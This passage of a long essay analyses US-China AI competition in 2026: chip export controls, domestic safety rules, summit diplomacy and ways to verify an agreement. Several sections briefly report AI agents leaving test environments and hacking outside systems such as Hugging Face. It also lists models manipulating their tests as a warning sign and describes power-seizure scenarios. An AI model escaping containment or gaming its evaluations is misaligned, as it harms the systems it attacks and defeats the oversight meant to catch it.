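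Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, one of its most powerful chips, to "approved customers" in China, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) reports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, BIS decides case by case whether China may have chips up to roughly the H200's level. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait for their chips, and that China gets no more than half as many as American customers do. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

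A proclamation signed the day before put a 25% duty on US imports of certain chips of this kind, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Nearly all such chips come from Taiwan and have to enter the country for testing, so the duty lets the government collect a share of the sales.

There have been few sales to share. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s by May, but that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress exports had been "minimal". Exports were low partly because Beijing hadn't approved the imports. In November, Nvidia assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

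The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with renting chips abroad. Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba had been training models on American chips in other countries' data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Several hundred chips of the H200's class count as significant. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials fear that middlemen will send chips on to China. It formally withdraws most of the Diffusion Rule.

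Oddly, a Chinese company that applies for H200s has some chance of approval if its data centre is in China, but under the January rule BIS presumes it will deny the licence if the data centre is in Malaysia.

### Four reasons to control the same chip

Part of the confusion comes from people supporting the same controls for different purposes, which imply different answers about when to lift them.

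Offensive realists and supporters of primacy would use chip controls to deny a rival power. The text of the November rule fits this purpose. It says the restrictions will "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports. (The rule calls these "Super Intelligence" models, but the Trump administration uses that name for AI of every kind.)

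Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the military case for denying China advanced chips, though he doesn't identify with a foreign policy school. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) draws on the centre's study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, which include requests for drone swarms, systems that help commanders make decisions, and underwater sensors that might track American submarines. Some ask for American-designed chips, and many mention DeepSeek's models, which the company trains on American hardware. Bresnick admits that target-recognition programs often don't need advanced chips, and treats the controls as a "delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time to prepare.

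Dodge and Hochberg want to deny China chips and also develop AI as quickly as possible, but the better denial works, the weaker the case for racing. Suppose the United States and China would each have a 20% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they built (p and r), and Americans think a superintelligence under China's control would be half as bad as extinction (d = 0.5). Building first is then the better choice for America only if China has more than a one-in-three chance of building one when America holds back (q). If chip controls cut that chance from 50% to 30%, America should hold back.

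Anthropic wants controls to preserve a lead that democracies can use to work on safety. This requires the same restrictions as denial, at least at first, but it succeeds only if American companies then slow down. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, would also have Washington finance data centres and training abroad so that other countries adopt American AI and, with it, democratic values. That is closer to primacy with liberal aims. The November rule could undermine this plan, since buyers in Singapore or Brazil may look for another supplier if an American one needs a licence.

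A classical realist in Kissinger's tradition could trade the chip controls for concessions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had turned them into a "bargaining chip". Bargaining with them can be reasonable, because China has no reason to make concessions over a ban that will never end. But the concessions in the 2025 trade truce were about rare earths, soybeans and the ingredients of fentanyl. If the United States uses the controls as leverage, limits on dangerous AI would be worth more than concessions on soybeans.

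For internationalists who favour institutions, chip controls can make it possible to count compute. Belfield's proposed agency and the inspectors of any future agreement would need to know where the chips are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its compute unless sellers and data centres check their customers. The January rule requires exporters to list remote users in China and several other countries, and the November rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Both rules create some of the records inspectors would need.

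The H200 decision looks different depending on which purpose matters most:

| Purpose | Closest school | What it implies for H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Deny a rival power | Offensive realism and primacy | Refuse them |
| Preserve a lead for safety | Internationalism through a democratic lead | Refuse them while the lead is short |
| Gain leverage for a deal | Classical realism | Allow them in return for limits on AI |
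| Make compute countable | Internationalism through institutions | Allow them to buyers who accept checks |

The two goals that conflict most are denying China chips and counting the chips it has. A ban pushes Chinese companies towards smuggled chips, which leave false records, and Huawei's chips, which leave no records in America. Counting would be much easier for an inspector if China had bought its chips openly.

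The official reason for the H200 decision, which isn't in the table, is that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as Kessler said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put a similar idea more bluntly in 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted" to American technology. Developers who depend on that technology would be hurt more by a later ban, so selling it to them could slowly build leverage. But according to Phenomenal World, the remark reminded Chinese officials of the opium trade. They told developers not to buy H20s, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

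### How far behind China is

The gap in computing power between the United States and China is very large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, has as much compute as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, from the same day, puts this at only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

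The largest American site had about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. So Horinger is now roughly as large as the largest American site was 27 months ago. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. If the record kept doubling at the same pace, Horinger would then be only about 3% as large as the record site.

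Chip production explains much of this. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and Huawei can't obtain enough of it. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two, the total computing power of Nvidia's output is about 200 times that of Huawei's now and would still be about 100 times as large in 2028.

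Yet Kyle Chan told Congress in April, in testimony published by Brookings, that Chinese models are several months or more behind American ones. He attributes China's ability to stay this close to more efficient methods, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. Someone who wants time for safety work should care about the lag in models, and a huge American advantage in hardware has produced a surprisingly short one.

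It is harder to say what the controls have contributed, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Chan thinks they have slowed it in the near term. Phenomenal World argues that either the controls kept American chips from DeepSeek, which then showed that it didn't need them, or DeepSeek got the chips anyway. But a company under a partial ban can get some of the chips it wants, use them well, and still fall behind because it can't get more.

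SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be almost nine times the 170 or so megawatts that Horinger has for its computers. If the estimate is even roughly right, better enforcement would slow China more than a ban on licensed sales, which have barely begun.

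Licensed sales could still become important. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The limit on China's share therefore matters, because China could buy more H200s if American purchases boomed.

### Self-sufficiency and retaliation

The standard objection to chip controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Chan offers some support for this. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41%. He thinks the controls of 2022 and 2023, after earlier restrictions on Huawei, led China to treat its long-standing ambition of self-sufficiency as a national emergency, and that they may speed up its chip industry over the medium and long term.

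Bresnick thinks it is too late to slow Chinese chipmaking by relaxing the controls. Chinese leaders identified chips as a weakness more than a decade ago, and they know that Washington could cut them off again at any time. They have told data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, even as companies seek American ones for their most demanding work. Selling H200s would therefore help Chinese AI without slowing Chinese chipmaking.

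These positions are compatible, because controls could have sped up Chinese chipmaking in 2022 even if lifting them in 2026 wouldn't slow it down. China's reluctance to accept the H200 supports Bresnick's view, since a government that could be lured back into dependence would presumably have taken the chips.

The clearest drawback of chip controls has been retaliation. China began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths in April 2025, and the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). The two countries were also fighting over tariffs, so chip controls weren't the only cause. But the retaliation worked. Bresnick writes that the rare-earth controls "spooked" the Trump administration into a "tech détente", in which it may be sacrificing a long-term advantage for short-term stability.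 In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off restricting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

The détente is limited. Washington announced the rule on rented chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders were friendly when they met on the day the rule took effect, but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

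The United States restricted chips partly to keep China's army from getting stronger, and China restricted minerals that American industry needs. A defensive realist would recognise this pattern, in which each country now has more reason to fear depending on the other. An offensive realist could accept that account and conclude that America should open mines before it tightens the chip controls again. A restrainer would ask whether the military threat justified controls with these consequences, and might limit them to buyers linked to the Chinese military. Such limits are hard to enforce because the same model can be used to write advertisements and to plan an attack.

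None of these controls directly reduces the risk that the United States loses control of its own AI, a risk it has to address domestically.

### Whether safety rules forfeit the race

The argument against domestic safety rules also relies on relative gains. If American companies have to test their models and Chinese companies don't, China catches up. Opponents of California's SB 1047 reasoned this way.

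The more a safety rule slows American companies, the more of their lead they lose. If testing made them 10% slower, they would lose about five weeks of progress a year, and a rival six months behind and moving at the old American speed would need five years to catch up. A six-month halt would let the same rival catch up by the time it ended. So the claim that regulation will lose the race may be true of a long pause but false of an audit. These figures assume steady progress. If AI increasingly speeds up research on better AI, even a short delay could grow.

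The best reply is that a country is less secure if it can't control its most powerful software, even if that software is the best in the world. The attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and on Australia's Medicare portal were early examples of this danger.

A government can use the rough calculation to weigh this benefit against the risk of coming second. Suppose a racing country has a 20% chance of losing the race and, if it wins, a 20% chance of losing control of its AI. Its rival would also have a 20% chance of losing control if it won, and the rival's safe success would be half as bad as extinction. Safety rules that halve the country's own risk, from 20% to 10%, are worth having unless they raise its chance of losing the race above 36%. Even a country that thought defeat as bad as extinction should accept the rules unless they raise that chance above about 29%.

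If alignment is hard, an offensive realist should therefore support safety rules even if they raise the chance of losing the race by a fair amount. But if each country has only a 2% chance of losing control of its AI and the rules cut the home country's risk to 1%, the rules are worth having only if the chance of losing the race stays below about 22%, or 21% if defeat is as bad as extinction.

### Two views from the Council on Foreign Relations

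Adam Segal, who directs the digital and cyberspace programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, applies the idea of a balance of power to companies as well as countries. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he describes the AI world as bipolar. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's large AI chip clusters and China had 15%. He thinks the United States also needs a "productive and predictable" balance between the government and its AI companies, and doesn't have one.

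Private investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024, while the government planned to spend about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. AI companies also understand their systems better than regulators do, so a government may be unprepared for a breakthrough or unaware of a serious weakness. Segal writes that a company that achieved superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, gain political influence or design new weapons to seize power.

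He concludes that Washington needs strong relationships with the companies and rules that support innovation. He warns that politicising the relationship or overreaching would slow progress and reduce trust in America abroad. His example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while the US was using its model to support operations in Iran.

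Segal is right that a government can use safety or security as a pretext for punishing a company. But his description of the danger supports stronger measures than he recommends. A realist wouldn't rely on a good relationship with a foreign state that might soon be able to seize power, and it is hard to see why a government should trust a company more. A balance between company and government also wouldn't be enough if the company lost control of its system, because neither would then be in charge.

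In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council, says American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, but that these goals conflict. His host, the *Foreign Affairs* editor Daniel Kurtz-Phelan, summarises the trilemma differently, with preventing a national security catastrophe as one of the goals. The difference matters because a government might calm the public with reassuring speeches that wouldn't stop a catastrophe.

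Mallaby doubts that whoever first builds AI that can improve itself will stay ahead for good, a belief he calls the "singularity delusion". He expects companies and armies to adopt new models slowly, because people argue over how to use them and want them supervised. The country that puts AI to work best may then win. This would weaken the case against safety rules, since losing a few weeks at the frontier matters little if adoption takes years.

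It doesn't make loss of control unlikely, however, because that can happen during testing, before any customer has a chance to be cautious.

Mallaby also suggests that a somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilising, because the only country to use nuclear weapons did so while it had a monopoly on them. Waltz made a similar argument for letting nuclear weapons spread slowly. The argument might apply to AI as a weapon, since two countries that can hurt each other have reason to be careful. But a second country with a powerful system could also lose control of it.

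### The White House accord and the AI Act

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a test of the claim that a government set on winning won't restrain its own companies. Trump signed it with companies on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

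The accord shows that fear of China doesn't rule out every precaution. It also reduces one disadvantage of being careful, because companies that compete mostly with one another take the same steps at the same time. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that thought an audit was making it lose its lead could withdraw. The auditors may start work a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards. An offensive realist could say the accord survives because companies give up little by following it. The accord would face a better test if an auditor advised a company to hold back a model while a Chinese competitor was catching up.

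The European Union has much stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

Concern for relative gains can explain why Europe was willing to go further. By Segal's count, Europe produced three notable models in 2024 and the United States produced forty, so Europe has less to lose and foreign companies bear much of the cost. Offensive realists might add that Europe has already lost the competition it is regulating. Yet Europe, as a customer, can sometimes impose conditions on American companies that their own government won't, and those companies have to decide whether they can afford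 to give up the European market.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, after both companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). If they are right, Europe can keep a dangerous product off its market but may not be able to regulate the tests in which a company could lose control of it before release. The American accord has no comparable penalties, but its safety teams and auditors would work inside the companies that run those tests.

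### Theory or domestic politics

Foreign policy theory seems to explain China's side of the chip dispute better than America's. China needed advanced chips but held back from buying them because it didn't want a rival to control its supply. Realists expect states under anarchy to avoid such dependence.

Washington's policy has changed too often for the same explanation to fit. Within about 18 months, one administration blocked the H20, then allowed it, allowed the H200, and then restricted rented chips. China didn't become less of a rival and then more of one in that time. Waltz himself said his theory explained broad patterns in international politics, not the foreign policy of a particular government.

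Domestic politics explains a good deal of chip policy. Huang lobbied the president, and Phenomenal World describes a split in the administration between security hawks and technology executives who saw export controls as lost revenue. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. The November rule came out under his bureau's name, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) shows that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Party affiliation explains less, since at the same July hearing Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, attacked Kessler over smuggled chips and Meeks attacked him over licences.

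Foreign pressure still mattered. China's rare-earth controls threatened American factories, which helps explain why the administration wanted a détente. Lobbying better explains why Nvidia's chips were part of it.

The schools settle even less about domestic safety rules. A government can use them to judge how dangerous it would be to fall behind, but not whether an audit would find a misaligned model. The accord's auditors might help, because they will see test results that foreign policy scholars don't. If they publish their findings, a government could at least replace an assumed value of p with one based on some evidence.

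## Agreements between rivals: the US-China talks of 2026 as a test of the schools

A government can restrict its chip exports and audit its own companies, but it needs an agreement to bind its rival. In 2026 the United States and China began to talk about AI more seriously. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November, and plan to meet again in mid-December. Realists, restrainers and internationalists expect different things from such talks, so the record offers some evidence about which school understands the situation best.

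### What each school would expect

The expectations in this table follow from each school's reasoning. They aren't forecasts that its members published.

| School | What to expect from the talks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive realism | Friendly statements, but nothing that binds either country | One government gives up a real advantage or admits the other's inspectors |
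| Defensive realism | Narrow limits on dangers that both countries fear, with checks | Both governments make promises that nobody can check |
| Restraint | Progress on AI as part of a wider easing of tension | Relations improve, but the AI race continues as before |
| Liberal internationalism | Regular talks that gradually gain staff, rules and inspectors | Talks lapse once the leaders lose interest |

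Advocates of restraint expect Beijing to accept limits more easily if Washington makes it feel safer. Supporters of a democratic lead would expect China to make a serious deal only once it was clearly losing.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the two countries would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals, apart from plans for a joint Board of Trade and similar steps. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more hopeful and suggested that the summit had helped the two countries approach AI more pragmatically, but any such effect took four months to appear.

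Meanwhile, the people building frontier AI asked for a slowdown. Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on 12 September, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly backed him. Leicht and Singer report that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to deliberately pace automated AI development.

Neither government welcomed the idea. Speaking in Ireland the next day, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", as ChinaTechNews reported in *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted that some regulation might be necessary but didn't say what kind, and he argued that winning would help with the risks. China's foreign ministry dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", which Leicht and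 Singer attribute partly to China's fear that the United States wants to contain its economy. An offensive realist would have expected both reactions, since each government seems to have considered who would gain from a slowdown before considering whether the danger was real.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. It was the first under Trump, as Biden's officials had held a round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. Xi was in Washington that week for a three-day summit. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that he called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs.

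On 26 September, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They also agreed to formalize the AI dialogue and scheduled its next session for November, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

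The incident channel could be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an attack by the US government. A quick call could prevent that mistake. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to learn what its agents had done. The channel also doesn't restrict what anyone may build.

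The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" Trump's choice of the term. This small disagreement over wording is useful context for the later announcements.

### The *Qiushi* article and the Shenzhen meeting

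On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned about an "intelligence explosion". According to a summary by jacquesthibs, the article said AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

*Qiushi* is written mainly for Party officials, and a government that wanted its officials to race for superintelligence would have little reason to tell them it might kill everyone. This weakens an objection offensive realists could raise, that the article is just an easy way to make Americans lower their guard.

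The article is weaker evidence about policy. It doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. It also appeared two months after the foreign ministry called American warnings fearmongering. Either official opinion changed in the autumn, or Chinese officials are more willing to discuss the danger when the warning doesn't come from an American company.

Three days after the article appeared, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the accounts of what they agreed don't match.

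In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), one sentence covers AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The rest of the report covers other topics, including trade, drugs, fraud and Taiwan. It says that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, but it doesn't mention joint guardrails or any AI commitment by Trump. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

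Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that competition wouldn't affect this agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

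The two accounts overlap on human control. Bessent's version applies to armed forces, while Xi's sentence covers AI in general and so comes closer to the problem of loss of control. But Xi only said what the countries should do. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments affirmed it. So far, the evidence for the 2026 understanding comes mostly from American officials.

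It also does not define involvement. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by an AI is involved in the decision but may not control it.

### What inspectors could check

A real slowdown would need verification, because each country might gain by cheating. Singer says the science of verification is "nascent" and that it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

Chips are the easiest to monitor, because inspectors could count them as they leave the factory. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Even Epoch AI, which is not an inspectorate, could estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

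Checking a large training run requires some access to the chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a method. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors could then test whether the saved records fitted a permitted run. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a developer used 1% of a site's chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time.

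The method doesn't work for chips that inspectors don't know about, such as those smuggled into China. For an accurate count, China would first have to disclose those chips, and Washington would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for the smuggling.

Algorithms are much harder to check, and better ones weaken any limit on compute. Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could use an eighth of the permitted compute to train a model that once required all of it. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

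Covert research inside a legal data centre may be the hardest problem. AI agents designing their successors run on the same chips as agents answering customers' questions, and both keep the chips busy. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, and Chatham House's researchers think China can't accept that kind of access. So the easiest agreement to verify would limit giant training runs, but the danger that worries Amodei most, AI that speeds up its own development, could grow without such a run.

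### When a lead compounds

Realists worry about relative gains in any deal. In trade the worry is often exaggerated, because a country that does slightly worse out of one deal can do better out of the next. AI may be different if being ahead helps a country extend its lead.

Suppose China follows the same path as the United States, three months behind. When each new generation of models takes six months to develop, China is half a generation behind. If AI speeds up research until a generation takes one month, the same three-month lag leaves China three generations behind.

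The pace of research also affects verification. If inspectors needed three months to discover a violation, the cheating country would gain a lead of half a generation at the slower pace, but three generations at the faster one. Its rival might tolerate the smaller lead and be unable to recover from the larger. An agreement would therefore be much easier to enforce if it began before research sped up, or if inspectors could catch cheating in days.

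Duncan Snidal, who later worked with Ho on institutions for AI, argued in 1991 that relative gains obstruct cooperation most when only two countries matter. With many countries, a state that loses a little to one partner can make up the loss with others. Frontier AI is close to the two-country case, so internationalists have less reason for optimism about it than about trade.

The type of limit also affects which country gains. If both slow down in the same proportion, China stays behind. If both have to stop at the same level of capability, the United States gets there first and waits while China catches up. The United States would therefore prefer a limit on speed and China a limit on capability, even if both were equally afraid of losing control of AI.

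### Four proposals for a deal

Four proposals from September and October 2026 try to get around these difficulties. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, written before the September talks, Singer (2026) says the American debate is stuck between people who want a full treaty and people who think China will cooperate only when it is desperate. He prefers small agreements on extreme risks, crises and verification tools, and expects each to build some of the trust that a larger agreement would need. That mechanism is internationalist, though he starts from each country's own interests.

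Singer tries to keep relative gains small by limiting what the experts tell each other. They would compare broad approaches but hold back the specific methods they use to provoke unsafe behaviour. They could discuss how to test more models for more threats, how to use AI to spot dangerous activity, and how to keep agents inside a test environment. The Americans could explain how they decided who should have access to Mythos. METR and Redwood Research's public report on the Hugging Face attack would give both sides a failure to study without revealing anything new.

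This is sensible but may be slow. Singer admits that neither country can yet confidently test whether a model is safe, so for some time the experts might mostly compare methods that don't work well enough. Small agreements also help only if there is time for larger ones to follow.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, is more ambitious. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, used to run Israel's authority against money laundering. She thinks the two governments shouldn't negotiate how fast AI may move, but should agree in advance on when to brake. She suggests several warning signs:

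- AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself.
- Models make more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests.
- Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities.
- A developer's use of compute rises unusually fast.
- Developers adopt practices that make it harder for people to see what their systems are doing.

If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was coming faster than the safeguards, both countries would slow or pause certain kinds of development before it arrived. Outsiders could detect the rise in compute, but for nearly everything else they would depend on records inside the companies. Wagman points out that having evaluators work inside companies, as Amodei proposes, doesn't tell Washington whether Beijing is complying.

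Her answer is that verification needn't be perfect if cheating is risky and costly enough. Suppose m is the chance of catching a cheat and G is what successful cheating is worth. Cheating doesn't pay if

m × penalty > (1 − m) × G

If the chance of detection is 30%, the penalty has to be more than 2.3 times as large as the prize to deter cheating. If the chance is 80%, a penalty a quarter as large as the prize is enough. Such penalties work well for ordinary violations. But a country that cheated its way to a decisive advantage might be too strong for anyone to punish, so detection would have to be early as well as likely.

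Wagman's brakes would also limit how far AI development could go. The United States is ahead, so it would probably see the warning signs first and have to slow down first. An American president would be more likely to accept the plan if a warning sign in either country made both brake, but China might then have to stop because of something an American company had done.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal to slow down if it has to stay in second place permanently. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China, so that a mutual deal looks better to Beijing than no deal. The obvious way to do this is to restrict China's access to compute.

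Salib and Goldstein's plan would use chip controls as something to bargain with, as a classical realist might. The November rule gives Washington more to offer, because Chinese companies want the rented chips it restricts but have ordered few H200s. But Bessent spoke of the restrictions as policy, not as something the United States might exchange for limits on AI. The Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) had advised Trump to preserve his leverage on technology rather than give it up for short-term stability. The plan works only if Trump is willing to trade that leverage for something better.

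China could also answer a threat with one of its own, as it did with rare earths. A government that signed because of a threat would have a strong motive to cheat later. Pressure might help secure an agreement, but it would make good inspections even more necessary.

Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, expect less. They think the United States and China aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about. That puts them closest to Singer, and they seem to have been right about September, when the two governments agreed to a channel and further talks but not to any limits.

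The proposals are partly compatible. Years of technical exchanges could produce the tests that Wagman's warning signs require. Combining the exchanges with throttling would be harder, since Chinese officials might not let their experts speak freely to a country that was threatening their industry. If dangerous abilities are years away, the exchanges should therefore come first. If they are months away, pressure might be the only approach that works fast enough, but there would be little time to build the inspections it calls for.

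### How the predictions have done

Offensive realism fits the record best so far. Neither country has accepted a limit on its AI or let in the other's inspectors, and the American rule on rented chips took effect the day the two leaders met.

But the other schools wouldn't have expected a binding agreement by now either. The first American and Soviet agreements to limit strategic arms took two and a half years to negotiate, even though the negotiators could count missiles. Suppose offensive realism implied a 99% chance of no binding deal by December 2026, and internationalism implied 95%. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now think offensive realism about 51% likely.

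Defensive realism did less well. The understanding on military AI is narrow, as the school would predict, but nobody has said how to verify it. Inspectors would struggle to do so, because an army could change its software in minutes once they left. The governments haven't agreed on anything about chips or data centres, which inspectors could check. A defensive realist might reply that neither leader wants a machine to start a war without him, so both would keep this promise anyway. That is probably true in peacetime, but in a fast-moving war an army might gain a good deal by not waiting for a human.

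The restrainers' expectation came partly true. The AI talks came with a wider easing of tension, including the trade board, the work on crisis communications, and a three-way summit with Russia that PBS News' *Trump’s Asia reset* (2026) expected to deal with nuclear weapons. Ordoñez's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found that the trip produced little beyond a joint statement. The easing hasn't reached the AI race itself. And the United States may have become friendlier because it needed Chinese minerals, not because it saw China as less of a threat.

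Internationalists can point to the incident channel and the regular dialogue, since many institutions begin this way. The analysts CBS News consulted thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. But the groups depend heavily on two leaders who currently like meeting each other. Supporters of a democratic lead might not have expected China to enter talks when it was only months behind, but China hasn't given anything up.

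We would learn more from a serious incident than from another summit. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, and Washington promptly told Beijing what had happened, even though this revealed something about America's best models. If internationalists had thought such a disclosure 60% likely and offensive realists 20%, the same undecided person should move from 50% to 75% in favour of internationalism.

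The leaders' December meeting at the G20 summit in Miami could also provide some evidence. According to AsiaOne, they will probably have to settle the future of their tariff truce there, so AI may get little time. If they return to the "joint guardrails", it would help if both governments published the same text.

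## Who has taken in the alignment argument, who sets it aside, and why

Someone who thinks people could lose control of AI has a reason to want talks between Washington and Beijing to succeed, whichever country is ahead in AI. But the likelihood of losing control can't be worked out from realism, restraint or internationalism, so each writer has had to decide how seriously to take the risk.

### Fourteen texts at four levels

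The table below sorts 14 texts by how much weight they give to loss of control. Some don't discuss it, and some mention it but give advice that ignores it. Others weigh it but treat something else as more important. The rest change their recommendations because of it.

The selection includes at least one text from every school and favours texts about superintelligence or the race for it. Fourteen texts can show that a school and a level occur together at least once, but not how often they do. Mearsheimer calls himself a realist, and Lonergan and Jensen argue for restraint by name. The other authors are listed under the school that their reasoning fits.

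Four of the texts are essays in the Perry World House and RAND volume. In one, Miles Brundage calls for worldwide safety standards that inspectors could check. This section takes the Pentagon AI strategy's position on alignment from a quotation in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Author and date | School | Evidence |
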